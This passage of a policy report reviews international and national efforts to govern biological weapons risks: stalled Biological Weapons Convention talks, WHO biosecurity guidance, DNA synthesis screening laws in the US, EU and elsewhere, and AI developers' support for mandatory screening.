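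In 2024, a single objection from Russia stopped a plan to adopt both mechanisms early. Many governments wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt them without waiting for the rest of the package. The plan had substantial momentum until Russia put forward its own reading of the Working Group's mandate near the end of the December session. The conference would have needed consensus to achieve anything, so the plan collapsed. According to CBW Events, thirty-nine countries, including the United States, signed a paper disputing Russia's reading, but it did not revive the plan.

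### What the United States, Russia and China want

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, which surprised many arms control specialists. He promised an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but gave no details of how it would work. AI could plausibly help inspectors search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. It couldn't reveal the purpose of work that leaves no trace in those sources, and governments would still have to agree on who controls the system and what data it can use.

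American diplomats have been more cautious in Geneva. In February 2026 they proposed limiting talks on verification to the BWC's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many countries objected, some because they want verification to also cover Article X. In August the United States questioned wording about legally binding measures and opposed language on gender and geographical balance among the scientific experts. Delegations from Africa, Latin America and Europe defended that language as long-established UN practice.

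Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two countries that raised objections in the sessions before August. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation on the BWC, among other subjects. Russia has defended the consensus rule most firmly. On the last day of the August session, Pakistan presented compromise wording for one paragraph on the science mechanism, and Russia asked to keep the older text because of its link to the consensus rule. Russia also wants members to declare military biological work that they do on other countries' territory. In 2022, it accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and failed to persuade the UN Security Council to investigate. More openness about such laboratories could be useful, but the accusation makes it hard for other governments to treat Russia's request as a neutral reform.

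China has called for years for a legally binding protocol to verify that members obey the Biological Weapons Convention. It risked little by doing so while the United States opposed such a protocol, and the real test of its support would be whether it accepted intrusive inspections of its own facilities. China has also promoted the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, voluntary principles for scientists that Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a global network of science academies published in 2021. The guidelines encourage researchers to consider how others might misuse their work and to teach students to consider this too.

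Even these guidelines were disputed. The 2025 draft "welcomed" them as one useful model. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference, although an American university had helped write the guidelines. Iran suggested that members merely "take note" of them. China replied that an earlier version had used "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events. If governments can't easily agree on how to mention a voluntary code, they are a long way from agreeing on a binding rule for AI tools.

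The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists loss of control over knowledge about biological weapons among the risks of AI. China and the United States therefore share this concern, but they do not yet have a joint plan to address it.

All the members seem willing to keep discussing verification, and there is a clear consensus that the 2027 Review Conference should create a new group on the subject. Under the 2025 draft, that group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations and the possible creation of "a dedicated organization or other international agency". So reforming the BWC could itself lead to a new international body. The group would report to the following Review Conference, so governments would probably not decide on an agency before 2032.

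### How close is an agreement?

CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed on about half of the draft by the end of the December 2025 session. By 21 August 2026 they had accepted 93.5 percent of it, either formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because Meyer had set the hardest subjects aside so that work on the rest could continue. All the agreement is provisional, so no government has to stand by any passage if the whole report fails.

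Only five negotiating days remained after August. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, said on his last day in Geneva that he was optimistic but that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal. He thought failure would send members back to where they were in 2021, before they had agreed to negotiate. Guthrie of CBW Events is almost as worried. He doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks after a failure, though he notes that diplomats often save their final compromises for the last few days.

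The final session opened on 7 December, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled it to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message, asked delegates to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms "the people and resources they need to succeed". Even if delegates adopted the report, the Review Conference would still have to approve both mechanisms in 2027, and any member could object there too.

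### What the World Health Organization can add

The World Health Organization (WHO) approaches the problem through public health and laboratory safety, which often makes it easier for scientists and health ministries to cooperate. Its 2022 global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences gives governments, research institutions, funders and publishers practical ways to spot and reduce the risks of dual-use work. An expert group has since advised the WHO on the subject, and in 2024 the organisation updated its laboratory biosecurity guidance. The WHO could help a health ministry write rules for risky research, including work that uses AI. But the framework is voluntary, and the WHO can't fine a DNA provider or force a laboratory to admit inspectors.

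The WHO also has less money and a smaller reach than it did in 2022. The United States, long its largest donor, left in January 2026, and the WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. American scientists can still follow WHO guidance, but their government no longer has a vote on its priorities. The remaining members are still negotiating a part of the Pandemic Agreement that would speed up sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fairer access to vaccines. They now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Faster sharing would help vaccine developers, but it could also make sequences available to people who want to misuse them, so the WHO would need good biosecurity advice even if it never regulated the DNA trade.

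## Can national laws and company commitments do the work without a new body?

Unlike the BWC and the WHO, national governments can penalise a company that ships dangerous DNA, but no major market yet has a law that makes suppliers screen every order. The United States has a new policy for buyers with federal research money, the European Union is debating a law, and China has no national screening rule. Elsewhere, screening depends mostly on promises by companies and scientists.

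### What companies and scientists have promised

DNA companies began screening before any government told them to. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first to check orders, and after the 2001 anthrax letters it agreed to test early screening software. In 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

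In 2009 two of the largest gene synthesis companies, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed checking orders automatically against a list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper than paying experts to review matches, but critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used. The two companies soon dropped the proposal, and that November they founded the IGSC with three others. Criticism alone had stopped a move to weaker checks, but the industry was small then. The same pressure seems less likely to work on the more than 700 providers that IBBIS has mapped.

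The IGSC's protocol sets common rules on how close a match should concern a company, when to escalate a case and what records to keep. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) explains that the aim was to stop customers from shopping around for a careless seller. Members attest to their own compliance. In the test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 12 of the 13 IGSC members filled orders they should have stopped. The test used one demanding scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often members catch simpler cases. The result is still far from the goal that Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which is for 90 percent of providers to pass realistic tests by 2030.

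In March 2024, scientists who design proteins with AI published their own commitments in a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign. More than 90 researchers signed it at launch. They agreed, among other things, to assess the risks of their AI systems, report worrying research, and buy DNA only from companies that follow industry-standard screening practices. Nobody audits the signatories, and the statement contains no penalties.

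The purchasing promise could still have some commercial effect, because protein designers need DNA to test their designs. But a signatory who buys from an IGSC member keeps the promise even if that company would fail a hard test. The statement also does not bind non-signatories who download a signatory's open-source tool.

### What the new US policy requires

In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended that federal research funding depend on buying synthetic nucleic acids from companies that screen orders. The government first adopted such a rule in 2024, under President Joe Biden. President Trump withdrew the order behind the rule and asked for a replacement with stronger enforcement. The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027.

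Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI, these suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

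Under the 2024 rule, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. Now NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test software and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A test like the one nearly all the IGSC members failed could become a routine condition of selling to American universities.

The policy also requires new benchtop synthesizers to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

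Institutions that break the rules can immediately lose their funding and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

Experts who spoke to *Science* welcomed the policy but identified several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the magazine's report. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that suppliers need not screen pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many older benchtop machines are already in laboratories, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them but doesn't require it. She added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways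 without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Endy's worry is well founded, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 3029* (2026), in the version that reached the House floor in July, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2027 to 2031. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to provide the money separately.

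### The gap for private buyers

A company, private laboratory or individual without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. NSTM-6 says agencies should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it gives nobody the power to require this. Other laws do apply to private buyers. For example, synthesising the smallpox virus without authorisation is a serious crime in the United States, and researchers need government permission to hold the genomes of some other dangerous viruses. But these laws restrict particular materials and don't require suppliers to screen orders for them.

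Two bipartisan bills are meant to close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would apply to sellers of synthesis machines and to any company that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, whoever pays for the order. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and its inspectors would audit companies and test them at random. A company that failed would get time to fix the problem. After that, courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

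S. 3741 also addresses two problems that a single supplier can't solve. It would create a shared system that could spot suspicious patterns across several suppliers' orders while protecting customers' privacy. It would have NIST prototype the function-predicting software that defenders still lack.

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026, and Cotton's office lists endorsements from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. Their support makes sense, given the free-rider problem. Mehta and Hopkins warn, however, that large suppliers can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, so a badly written law could protect the biggest companies from competition.

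The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In the next Congress, NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills and also cover American suppliers' foreign customers. S. 3741 wouldn't apply to a US company that sold only abroad.

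### Europe, Britain, New Zealand and China

The European Commission proposed a stricter law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, whether its customers are publicly or privately funded. Businesses would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Member states would carry out audits and could fine companies up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue above $15 million, the maximum fine would exceed the maximum award in S. 3741.

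The EU's 27 national governments would enforce the Act, some probably more strictly than others. European suppliers don't have to comply yet because the EU hasn't adopted it. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that covers much the same topics, including customer checks and benchtop machines. A supplier that ignores the guidance faces no fine, and Britain has no rule comparable to the American one under which a university can lose its grants.

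New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would give regulators power to approve and oversee DNA providers and would make non-compliance an offence. These DNA screening rules have stalled with the rest of the bill because politicians disagree about its separate provisions on genetically modified organisms.

China has more influence on the world's DNA supply than Britain or New Zealand, but Mehta and Hopkins report no national policy on screening there. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say they follow its rules. Their commitment is useful, but it is self-declared, as it is for members elsewhere, and smaller Chinese companies have made no such promise.

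Mehta and Hopkins partly attribute the pattern to personal contacts. Officials in the United States, Britain, the EU and New Zealand belong to informal networks that discuss these policies, while China and India have weaker diplomatic ties with the United States. The explanation is plausible for New Zealand, which has a small market and little commercial reason to act early. It also suggests that regular contact between officials can spread rules without a treaty, provided someone includes Chinese and Indian officials.

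### Can American buying power spread the rules?

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States could achieve much of this through trade. American buyers make about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. A foreign supplier that wants their business would have to meet American standards, and might then screen its other customers' orders too. On this reasoning, a US law could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to comply even if their government signed no agreement.

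The two researchers expect international standards to help. If American rules build on ISO 20688-2, a supplier could use one certificate in several markets, and trade agreements could commit governments to accept each other's certificates. The United States already uses its funding to influence research abroad. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, lists foreign research without proper oversight among the work that is "too risky to pursue".

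The estimate of half of world orders is optimistic for now. The market figures come from commercial forecasts and vary with the products they include. More importantly, the estimate assumes a law that covers the whole US market, and NSTM-6 covers only part of it. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that federal money pays for 75 percent of American life sciences research, but drug companies are among the main buyers of DNA and many of their orders fall outside the policy. Even half of orders would probably fall short of the coverage IFP considers necessary based on its modelling, although IFP counted providers, not orders.

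Three orders for the same sequence of concern show how far the rules reach:

| Order | Under NSTM-6 from October 2027 | If Congress also passed S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| A US university with a federal grant buys DNA | The university must use a certified supplier, at home or abroad | The supplier would also have a legal duty to screen |
| A privately funded US company buys DNA | No duty to screen | The supplier would have to screen, even if it were based abroad |
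| A buyer and supplier are both outside regulated markets | No duty to screen | Still no duty, unless the supplier also sold to people in the United States |

The private American company's supplier may well screen its orders anyway, because the supplier probably has federally funded customers too and already owns the software. But NTI stresses that nothing requires it to screen those orders. A supplier can run software on every order at little extra cost, but reviewing matches and checking customers takes staff time, so it has a reason to limit that work to orders where the law requires it.

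American buying power doesn't influence buyers and suppliers outside regulated markets. A supplier with no American customers loses no business by ignoring American rules, and it may gain buyers who want to avoid paperwork. Like IBBIS's public map, a list of certified suppliers could also help attackers identify companies that don't screen, and Monrad and colleagues want policies to prevent that.

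Distrust may also limit the reach of American rules. Mehta and Hopkins report that nearly all independent screening services are based in the United States, and they propose tax breaks and export finance to help these firms sell abroad. But foreign companies were wary of earlier screening software funded by the US government. Under NSTM-6, verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A Chinese supplier might accept this reporting for its American customers but refuse it for everyone else, which would protect the American market without making China's much safer.

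### Whom AI developers want to regulate

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for DNA suppliers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a US think tank that helped organise the letter. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates the letter to 3 June and lists life scientists, security experts and former White House officials among the other signatories. IBBIS's executive director also signed.

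The signatories want suppliers to keep records of orders as well as screen them, so that investigators could connect orders that looked harmless separately. They also argue that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it. They asked Congress to set one national standard before its session ends. Legislators in California and New York have introduced their own screening bills, and suppliers would rather not follow different rules in each state.

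The law that the AI companies want would put the duties and most of the costs on another industry. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and several DNA manufacturers also signed the letter. Wormuth, who heads NTI and also signed, supports mandatory screening but sees it as one of several layers of protection. Another is managed access to biological AI tools, which would place duties on AI developers.

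AI companies have mostly written the rules for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both were following published policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Such policies can lead to expensive precautions, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. The policies also don't bind the academic groups that release many of the biological design tools.

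AI developers have shown some interest in international bodies. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit the most advanced projects, for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They did not propose an agency for DNA or biological design tools. The companies have given more modest support to international work on biosecurity. Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent staff to NTI's forum on AI and biology, and Microsoft pays for IBBIS to look after hazardous data. In June 2026 their chief executives asked for binding rules in American law.
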